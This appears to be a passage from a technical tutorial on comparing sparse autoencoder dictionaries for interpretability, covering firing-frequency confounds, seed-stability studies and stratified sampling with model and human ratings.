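The choice of make-up matters when one dictionary is better in some bands and worse in others. Suppose a new dictionary scores 5 points higher than A in the rare band, 5 points lower in the middle band and the same in the frequent band. If the band scores are averaged using A's make-up, the new dictionary beats A by 1.25 points, but with C's make-up it loses by 1.75. Both figures are correct, but the scores for each band describe this pair better than any single average.

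### Matching L0 is not enough

B has almost four times A's L0, so a careful researcher probably wouldn't compare the two. Dictionary C is a more realistic problem, since its L0 is within three of A's. It still scores 4.5 points lower than A, entirely because of its make-up.

Moving 3,000 latents from the rare band to the middle one turns A into C. This lowers the average by $0.30\times(90-75) = 4.5$ points but adds only 2.7 to L0. The 500 frequent latents contribute 50 to L0 in both dictionaries, so a large change among the other latents barely affects L0.

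Excluding latents can even reverse the result. Suppose a study only rates latents that fire at least 30 times in 100,000 tokens. Latents in the rare band fire about ten times, so the study excludes nearly all of them. Of the remaining latents, 68% are interpretable in A and 71% in C. C now leads because frequent latents make up only one in 14 of its remaining latents, compared with one in eight of A's.

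Samples also differ in make-up by chance, but the usual confidence interval already allows for this. In dictionary A, about 16% of the variance in the labels lies between the bands, so chance differences in make-up cause about 16% of the sampling variance. The interval doesn't allow for the effect of an exclusion rule, because that effect would be the same in every sample.

### How a real difference can disappear

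Suppose a fourth dictionary, D, has C's make-up but scores 5 points higher than A in every band. Its uniform average is 81.75%, almost the same as A's 81.25%, because its make-up lowers the average by 4.5 points and nearly cancels its advantage within bands. Even a study that rated thousands of latents from each dictionary would probably find no significant difference.

If D were only 3 points better than A in every band, it would score 79.75% and appear worse. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

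### A matched comparison that found nothing

Another way to adjust for frequency is to match each latent in one group with a latent of similar frequency in the other. As with dictionaries of different widths, this can leave only a small and unusual part of the frequency range to compare.

Jedryszek and Crook encountered this problem while studying Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain, called a residue, corresponds to a token in a language model. They wanted to know whether latents that reappear when training starts from a different random *seed* are easier to interpret. If so, researchers could save money by having a language model rate only those latents.

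They used three dictionaries from the middle of the model's 48-layer trunk, each trained from a different seed. Each dictionary has 2,048 latents, 256 of which are active on each residue. They paired each latent in the first dictionary with one in each of the other two and defined its *stability* as the average similarity between the decoder directions in each of the two pairs. They counted a latent as stable if its stability was at least 0.5.

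Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the latents by intruder detection. In each trial, it saw five stretches of protein, each 33 residues long with some residues highlighted, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. In the other four, the highlights showed where the latent fired. A latent passed if the model picked correctly at least half the time, whereas guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The first design compared the most stable latents with the least stable ones, matched on frequency, and found no difference in interpretability. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latents were clearly interpretable, so even a strong relationship would be hard to detect. Suppose stable latents were eight times as likely to be clearly interpretable, but only 0.5% of unstable ones were. With 50 latents in each group, there would typically be about two clearly interpretable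 latents in the stable group and none in the unstable group, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

A broader sample did show a correlation between stability and interpretability. However, part of it came from latents for single amino acids, which were both stable and interpretable by construction. The researchers then sampled 150 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, and 141 of these met their other requirements:

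| | Latents | Passed | Share that passed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 17 | 9 | 53% | 31% to 74% |
| Unstable | 124 | 8 | 6.5% | 3% to 12% |

Jedryszek and Crook chose the band after the null result, using other evidence about where stability helped, and they warn readers to interpret the numbers with this in mind. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance in a study planned from the start (p = 0.000008), but the p-value doesn't account for the earlier attempts. The gap may also be a different size in other bands.

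A separate check without a language model suggests that the relationship isn't confined to the band they chose. They compared 12,204 latents from 21 layers with 15 known properties of proteins, such as helices and disulfide bonds. A latent counted as interpretable if its best F1 score for any of these was more than 0.05 above the score with shuffled labels. The next table shows how much more common interpretable latents were among the stable ones than in the band as a whole:

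| Frequency band | Ratio for stable latents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.88 | 1.35 to 2.52 |
| 20th to 60th percentile | 1.97 | 1.72 to 2.24 |
| 60th to 80th percentile | 1.08 | Includes 1 |
| Highest fifth | 1.03 | Includes 1 |
| All latents | 1.47 | 1.29 to 1.67 |

These bands pool all the layers. With bands defined separately for each layer, the ratio was also above 1.4 between the 60th and 80th percentiles, but the highest fifth still showed no effect.

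The null result from the matched comparison may therefore have been correct for the most frequent latents, but applying it to the whole dictionary would have been a mistake.

### Stable latents or amino-acid detectors?

The two groups can differ in more than frequency. Latents that fire on a single kind of amino acid seem to have had an advantage on the intruder test, and they were more common among the stable latents.

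Over 5,640 trials, the language model picked the right stretch 34.3% of the time. A simple rule based only on which amino acids the highlights contained scored 36.3%, and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with the language model also passed with this rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the genuine stretches, the language model scored 15.3%, no better than guessing.

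Call a latent *pure* if at least half of its firings are on one amino acid. (Jedryszek and Crook also require at least 20 firing residues.) Their published counts are enough to divide the stable and unstable latents further:

| | Stable latents that passed | Unstable latents that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 9 of 10 | 5 of 15 |
| Not pure | 0 of 7 | 3 of 109 |

We can apply the decomposition to this table, using purity instead of frequency bands. The gap between stable and unstable latents is 46 points. About 28 of these come from make-up, since 59% of the stable latents are pure compared with 12% of the unstable ones. The other 18 come from different pass rates among latents of the same kind.

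The second part is uncertain because it depends mainly on 25 pure latents. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether stability helped predict which latents pass once they knew each latent's purity, and the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.06). They also thought of using purity only after seeing how it related to the results on these same latents, so it needs testing on new ones.

A latent that detects one amino acid is interpretable, so the 28 points are not an error. But they could mislead someone who takes the test as evidence that stable latents represent more complex biology. The stability cutoff would have removed all four of the study's latents for zinc-binding sites and one for a histidine in a motif found in certain enzymes. Comparisons with known protein annotations and sequences supported all five interpretations.

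### Latents that appear in only one training run

The same issue arises in language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. For every two dictionaries, they paired each latent in one with a latent in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a latent *shared* if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each, and an *orphan* otherwise.

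Only 42% of latents were shared between the first two dictionaries. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight.

They then scored every latent in two of the dictionaries by detection. Latents shared by more dictionaries had higher scores on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents.

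This comparison didn't control for frequency. It grouped latents only by how many dictionaries shared them, and the groups differed in how often their latents fired. The most frequent latents tended to be shared by all nine dictionaries, and the rarest tended to be orphans. At frequencies in between, the pattern partly reversed, and many orphans fired more often than the average fully shared latent.

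Because the pattern is so irregular, it is hard to say whether controlling for frequency would widen or narrow the gap in scores. The most frequent shared latents probably lowered their group's average. The rarest orphans could have raised or lowered the orphans' average, depending on how many were meaningless leftovers from training.

Paulo and Belrose scored every latent in both dictionaries, so sampling error isn't the issue here. They also counted how often the latents in one dictionary fired over 10 million tokens. They could therefore make the comparison within frequency bands by regrouping the existing scores.

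Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a larger version of this experiment with 96 TopK dictionaries for layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%.

They allowed for this difference in one of their tests, which measured how much the reconstruction worsened when they removed latents. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and removing the unstable latents still did much less damage.

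They made no such adjustment when they compared interpretability. Stable latents had higher detection scores than unstable ones and were 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect score. Frequency alone probably doesn't explain this, because frequent latents usually score worse. The stable latents' higher frequency should have lowered their scores, so adjusting for it might well widen the gap.

Stable and unstable latents also differ in what they detect. Among latents with reasonably good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Matching on frequency wouldn't necessarily remove this difference.

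### When adjusting removes a real effect

Adjusting for frequency makes the most sense when the frequencies differ for a reason unrelated to the comparison. For example, the researchers might have run the dictionaries on different text, used a cutoff that excluded more latents from one dictionary than from the other, or compared dictionaries of different widths. Adjustment also helps offset the advantage balanced tests give rare latents.

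The argument against adjusting for firing frequency is that a training method may make a dictionary more interpretable by changing how often its latents fire. Comparing latents only within frequency bands would then remove that benefit from the result. The penalty that Smith and colleagues tested is designed to change firing frequencies, and binary activations apparently change them as a side effect. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a method by Chen and colleagues (2025) that assigns latents to groups and adjusts their biases so that each group fires at a target frequency.

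Suppose dictionary B has so many frequent latents because of its training method. After adjustment, B appears as good as A, but anyone who uses B still has to deal with 1,600 frequent latents that nobody can interpret, compared with 400 in A.

The unadjusted difference is the *total effect* of switching from one dictionary to the other, including any change in how often latents fire, so it is the one that matters to someone choosing which dictionary to use. The adjusted difference is a *within-band effect*, which is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a method does anything beyond changing those frequencies.

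The same choice comes up with characteristics other than frequency. In GPT-2, with about 60 active latents per token, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 10% of latents were unstable in a TopK dictionary but only 0.3% in one trained with an L1 penalty. If stable latents are easier to interpret, a comparison that adjusted for stability would ignore one of the L1 dictionary's advantages. (The L1 dictionary also reconstructed the activations less accurately, which an interpretability score doesn't show.)

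Zhang and Wang found that dictionaries with a lower L0 tended to concentrate more of their activation in a few dominant latents. In GPT-2 Small, this was true for 17 of the 18 combinations of width and SAE type. Adjusting for dominance when comparing dictionaries with different L0s could therefore remove part of L0's effect.

A within-band comparison can also give the wrong answer to its own question, because a training method can move latents from one band to another. Consider a dictionary with 1,000 live latents and a new method that splits each of its most frequent latents into three:

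| Firing frequency | Old dictionary | New dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 latents, none interpretable | No latents |
| 10% | No latents | 300 latents, 180 interpretable (60%) |
| 5% | 900 latents, 720 interpretable (80%) | 900 latents, 720 interpretable (80%) |
| **Whole dictionary** | 72% interpretable | 75% interpretable |

L0 is 75 in both dictionaries. The new method leaves 900 latents unchanged and replaces 100 uninterpretable ones with 300, most of which are interpretable, so the overall share of interpretable latents rises.

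Suppose a researcher uses two bands, one for frequencies between 1% and 20% and one for anything higher. The higher band is empty in the new dictionary, so only the lower band allows a comparison. The interpretable share in that band has fallen from 80% to 75%, because the newly split latents have joined it and are interpretable less often than the ones already there. The adjusted comparison therefore favours the old dictionary, even though the new method made no latent harder to interpret.

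Narrower bands would avoid the false decline here, because the latents at 5% would be in a separate band. But the 10% and 30% bands would each contain latents from only one dictionary, so the comparison would show no effect. To measure the improvement, the researcher would have to trace the 300 new latents back to the 100 they replaced.

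## How should a sample be drawn and reported?

Comparing dictionaries band by band requires enough ratings in every frequency band, and a simple random sample may not provide them. If we drew 200 latents at random from dictionary A, we would get ten from the frequent band on average, but five or fewer about 6% of the time. In *stratified sampling*, researchers divide the sampling frame into groups, or strata (here the frequency bands), and draw a random sample of a preset size from each.

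### The estimator and its error

Suppose band $b$ has $M_b$ of the frame's $M$ latents, so its share is $W_b = M_b/M$. We draw $n_b$ latents from it and find an average score of $\bar y_b$. The estimate of the uniform average is

$$\hat y = \sum_b W_b\,\bar y_b$$

Each band's sample is right on average for its own band, so this sum is right on average for the whole frame, however we split the ratings. The draws in different bands are independent, so their variances add:

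$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat y) = \sum_b W_b^2\left(1-\frac{n_b}{M_b}\right)\frac{S_b^2}{n_b}$$

Here $S_b^2$ is the variance of the scores within band $b$, which is about $p_b(1-p_b)$ for yes/no labels. The factor in brackets corrects for drawing without replacement.

Cochran (1977) notes in *Sampling Techniques* that this variance depends only on variation within strata, here the bands. Differences between bands add no error, because we know each band's share exactly from counting its latents.

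For the frequency-weighted average, each band's share of all firings replaces $W_b$. If the latents in a band fire about equally often, $\bar y_b$ can stay unchanged. In a band that runs from 1% to 10%, $\bar y_b$ must also be a frequency-weighted average, which researchers can get by drawing latents in proportion to their frequency within the band.

### Dividing 200 ratings among the bands

*Proportional allocation* gives each band the same share of the ratings as it has of the latents, which for dictionary A means 120, 70 and 10. *Stratification*, a chapter of a survey-sampling text, shows that this lowers the variance of a simple random sample by

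$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_b W_b\,(\bar Y_b-\bar Y)^2$$

where $\bar Y_b$ and $\bar Y$ are the true averages for the band and the frame. In dictionary A, the reduction is 16% of the variance, which only lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.5 percentage points.

*Neyman allocation* minimises the variance for a given number of ratings by giving more of them to bands where scores vary more:

$$n_b = n\,\frac{W_b S_b}{\sum_c W_c S_c}$$

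If ratings cost more in some bands than in others, Cochran also divides each band's share by the square root of its cost per rating. Ratings of rare latents might cost more because researchers have to search more text for examples. If they cost four times as much, the share of ratings given to that band would be halved relative to the other bands.

With equal costs, Neyman allocation samples 103, 86 and 11 latents from the three strata of dictionary A, and the standard error is almost the same as with proportional allocation. The gain is small because the standard deviation of yes/no labels only varies from 0.3 when 90% are yes to 0.5 when 50% are.

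The choice matters much more for the frequency-weighted average. The next table gives both standard errors in percentage points:

| Design | Rare band | Middle band | Frequent band | Error of uniform average | Error of weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 120 | About 70 | About 10 | 2.8 | About 12 |
| Proportional | 120 | 70 | 10 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Neyman, for the uniform average | 103 | 86 | 11 | 2.5 | 11.2 |
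| Balanced | 80 | 67 | 53 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Nearly equal | 70 | 70 | 60 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Neyman, for the weighted average | 2 | 14 | 184 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

(These figures leave out the correction for drawing without replacement, which would reduce the 4.8 to 4.5 and the 2.8 in the last row to 2.3.)

Moving 50 ratings from the rare band to the frequent one raises the error of the uniform average by only 0.3 points but cuts the error of the weighted average by more than half. A simple random sample would need about 1,200 latents to estimate the weighted average as precisely as the 70/70/60 split. The balanced design spreads part of the budget evenly across the bands (150 ratings in the table) and the rest in proportion to band size. *Stratification* recommends this design when a survey needs both local and overall results.

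Cochran gives an example in which large cities dominate a population total, much as frequent latents dominate the firings. The task is to estimate the total population of 64 American cities in 1930, which was 19.6 million, from a sample of 24. A simple random sample has a standard error of 2.4 million. Treating the 16 largest cities as their own stratum lowers this to 1.4 million with proportional allocation (6 large and 18 smaller cities) and to 1.0 million with 12 from each group.

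With only ten frequent latents, even the margin of error is unreliable. There is an 11% chance that all ten fail, and the estimated standard error of the weighted average would then be close to zero. For small strata, Cochran uses Student's t distribution, which gives wider intervals. Here it would raise the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.26, giving a margin of 26 points either way.

Neyman allocation also requires the standard deviations $S_b$, which are unknown before rating. They can be guessed from a language model's confidence in its own scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on human judgments of language model outputs. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on mean squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the model was almost certain about one group of answers, so the method cut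 that group's ratings from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. For yes/no labels, an even or balanced split is safer and loses little precision.

### Rating every dense latent

Business surveys often put the largest firms in their own stratum. If a band of latents is small enough, researchers can go further and rate every latent in it, which removes the band's sampling error.

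The made-up dictionary of 100,000 latents has 100 dense ones, which produce 40% of its firings. If researchers can rate 200 latents, they could rate all 100 dense ones and draw the other 100 from the remaining latents with enough examples. The weighted average would have a standard error of about 2.4 points if those remaining latents fired equally often, and more if they didn't.

Rating all the dense latents also makes it practical to examine each one more closely, for instance by reading longer passages or checking whether the latent tracks position.

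### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

In a 70/70/60 sample from dictionary A, about 64% of the rated latents would be interpretable, compared with 81% of the dictionary. The plain average is too low because the frequent band makes up 30% of the sample but only 5% of the dictionary.

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this. If latent $i$ had probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample, the estimate is

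$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, and *Stratified Sampling*, a set of online notes, derives its variance for stratified samples. When the sample is stratified, $\pi_i = n_b/M_b$ and the formula reduces to the stratified estimator. Each rated latent from the rare band then represents 86 latents, and each rated latent from the frequent band represents about eight.

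Researchers could also apply this idea without bands by drawing latents with probability proportional to the square root of their frequency. This is a compromise between drawing uniformly and drawing in proportion to frequency. For dictionary A, 200 such draws would include about 37 rare, 67 middle and 96 frequent latents. If researchers divided the weighted sum of scores by the sum of the weights, instead of by a fixed total, the standard errors would be about 3.6 points for the uniform average and 3.8 for the weighted one.

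Reweighting only works if every latent had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. It can't make the 30 latents with the largest effect on a task represent the whole dictionary, because the other latents had no chance of being selected.

### Scoring every latent with a language model

A language model can score the whole dictionary, so the average has no sampling error. Paulo and Belrose did this for two dictionaries of 32,768 latents in their study of random seeds. They reported an average score of 0.72, with a quarter of the explanations scoring below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80.

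Writing explanations for 131,072 latents and scoring them by detection would cost about $800 at the prices Paulo and colleagues give. *Embedding scoring*, which compares vectors for the explanation and the passages, would cost less than a tenth as much. However, in a test on 81 explanations, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing.

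Scoring every latent does not correct errors in the scores. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports scores for 16,299 of a dictionary's 16,384 latents. The language model it studies takes both medical images and text as input, but the model that wrote the explanations was given only text. Its explanations could easily have missed the meaning of every latent that responds to something in an image.

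The choice of scoring model can matter far more than sampling error. In the 2025 version of Paulo and Belrose's intruder study, people picked the intruder 65% of the time on 56 latents, while Llama 3.1 8B picked it 27% of the time. If that gap held for the rest of the dictionary, even scoring every latent with Llama 3.1 8B would give an average 38 percentage points too low.

The choice of text also affects the mean score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of four scoring methods. One of them, *simulation*, scores an explanation by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For a dictionary trained on Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text. Mean detection scores varied less, from 0.66 to 0.69. By comparison, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard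 error of a mean over 250 latents is about 0.013.

They also varied the choice of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together with the choice of text, these accounted for more of the variance in scores than the type of SAE, for every method and both language models tested. Some of the variation between texts may be genuine, because a latent can be specific to one kind of text. The estimates are also approximate, because each condition had 100 to 267 latents. Still, if two papers use different scoring procedures, their scores for whole dictionaries could differ for reasons unrelated to the dictionaries.

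### Correcting the model's average with human ratings

A *two-phase estimator* combines the two kinds of rating. A language model scores every latent, people rate a random sample of $n$, and the average gap between the two on that sample corrects the model's average:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}(y_i - m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's score and $y_i$ the human one. If the model's average over the whole dictionary is 55%, and people score the sampled latents 10 points higher on average than the model does, the estimate is 65%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general framework for such corrections, with confidence intervals that are valid however bad the model's predictions are.

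A bad model can still make the estimate less precise. Because the model has scored every latent, sampling error comes only from the gaps between human and model scores, so the estimate's variance is $\operatorname{Var}(y-m)/n$. An estimate from human ratings alone has variance $\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$. The correction therefore helps only if the gaps vary less than the human scores. If human and model scores have the same spread, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

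A formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that, for yes/no labels, the variance of the gap between the model's and the human's labels is the share of latents on which they disagree, minus the square of the difference between their averages. If people find 80% of latents interpretable, the variance of their labels is 0.16. If a model had the right average but disagreed with people on 20% of latents, the variance of the gap would be 0.20, and using the model would make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone. If it disagreed on only 10%, 100 human ratings combined with the model's labels would be as precise as 160 human ratings alone.

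Multiplying every model score by a coefficient $\lambda$ before applying the correction can make a weak model useful. With the best value, $\lambda = \operatorname{Cov}(y,m)/\operatorname{Var}(m)$, the variance is

$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(y)}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and model scores. This is never larger than the variance of human ratings alone. For example, take a model that passes 90% of interpretable latents and 30% of the others, in a dictionary that is 80% interpretable. The plain correction makes 100 human ratings worth about 115, and the best coefficient raises this to about 150.

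*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's scores and human labels. In its tests, a judge at that level made a set of human labels as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. Some models exceed this threshold on the intruder task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 (0.71 squared) with human scores on Paulo and Belrose's 56 latents. If that held across a dictionary, 100 human ratings combined with the judge's scores would be as informative as about 340 human ratings alone.

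The best coefficient is unknown in practice, and estimating it from a small sample adds noise. PPI++ is a method that estimates it from the data. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that PPI++ gave only a marginal improvement in a comparison of human and model preferences, because the two were only weakly correlated.

Using the model's scores to choose the sample may capture most of the benefit more simply. Liu and colleagues sorted outputs into ten bins by model score, drew a proportional sample from each and averaged the human ratings. On preference data, sampling without these bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. With the bins, the best linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Fewer bins can work better when there are few labels. At 100 labels, ten bins in each of four task groups left most bins with two labels, and five bins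 gave a lower error.

For dictionaries, the correction should be calculated separately for each frequency band, since standard tests may underrate frequent latents more than rare ones. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that stratified corrections gave narrower intervals than either a single correction or human labels alone. If the model scores dictionary A's rare latents 2 points too high, the middle ones correctly and the frequent ones 12 points too low, correcting these errors lowers the uniform average by 0.6 points but raises the weighted average by 11 points.

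Two-phase estimation doesn't seem to be common in interpretability research, and none of the interpretability studies described here uses it. Researchers more often collect human ratings to check whether they can trust a model's scores. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, validates GPT-4o's ratings against those of human annotators. If the latents in such a check are a random sample, researchers could also use the same human ratings to correct the model's average, without collecting more.

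### Choosing the bands

Bands that each hold the same number of latents work poorly for the weighted average. If we divided dictionary A into thirds by frequency, the top third would contain all 500 frequent latents and 2,833 from the middle group. Splitting 200 ratings evenly across the thirds would cover only about ten frequent latents, no more than a proportional sample would. Bands that each cover a factor of ten in frequency, with a separate band for dense latents, avoid this problem. If every dictionary has the same cutoffs, a comparison within a band also covers the same range of frequencies, which percentiles don't guarantee.

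Each extra band leaves fewer ratings for the others. Estimating the error takes at least two ratings per band, and a useful estimate for a single band takes several dozen. With 200 ratings, three to five bands seem reasonable.

Researchers should choose the cutoffs and the number of ratings per band before they see any scores. Otherwise, they may report whichever band happens to show a difference. Jedryszek and Crook chose their band after a null result, but they said so, which lets readers discount the p-value. Using early ratings to decide how to divide the remaining ones can also make the usual intervals too narrow. When Liu and colleagues did this on question-answering data and pooled all the labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

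It also helps to measure firing frequency on one sample of text and take the passages for rating from another sample of the same kind. Suppose a latent fires 50 times in one unusual document. If researchers use the same text for both purposes, the latent looks fairly frequent, and its examples look alike because they share a source. A second sample would probably show that it is rare. Some latents will have too few examples in the second sample, and researchers should report the number of such latents instead of quietly replacing them.

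Frequencies measured on a limited amount of text are noisy. A latent that fires on one token in a million will fire about 10 times on average in 10 million tokens, but anything from 4 to 16 times would be unsurprising. This noise can put some latents in the wrong band, which blurs the differences between bands but doesn't bias the uniform average, since the estimator only needs the number of latents assigned to each band.

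### What a report should state

Reports often describe how the latents were drawn but not the pool they were drawn from. *ScopeSAE* describes drawing 100 latents uniformly at random, but from a pool that had already passed filters for activation and number of contexts. Readers need the size of that pool to know how much of the dictionary the average covers. When van der Ben and colleagues applied a similar filter, requiring ten activating examples, they lost 51% of the latents for one of their two language models.

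They propose a checklist for the scoring procedure that covers the text, the choice of examples, the number of independent draws, the explaining model and a measure of stability. To make the sample equally clear, a report should also state:

- the layer, the place within it, the width and L0
- the dataset, number of tokens and passage length used to measure firing frequency
- the sampling frame, with every exclusion and the share of the dictionary it removes
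- the cutoffs of the frequency bands, the number of latents in each and the number rated
- the score in each band, with an interval
- the uniform and frequency-weighted averages, with intervals

For dictionary A, which has no exclusions, the results of a 70/70/60 sample might look like this:

| Firing frequency | Latents | Share of firings | Rated | Interpretable | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
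| 0.01% | 6,000 | 1% | 70 | 63 (90%) | 81% to 95% |
| 0.1% | 3,500 | 6% | 70 | 53 (76%) | 65% to 84% |
| 10% | 500 | 92% | 60 | 12 (20%) | 12% to 32% |

The estimated uniform average is 82%, with a 95% interval of 76% to 87%. The estimated weighted average is 24%, with an interval of 15% to 34%. Readers can use the band scores to calculate averages that the researchers didn't report. For example, the uniform average would be 77% with dictionary C's make-up.
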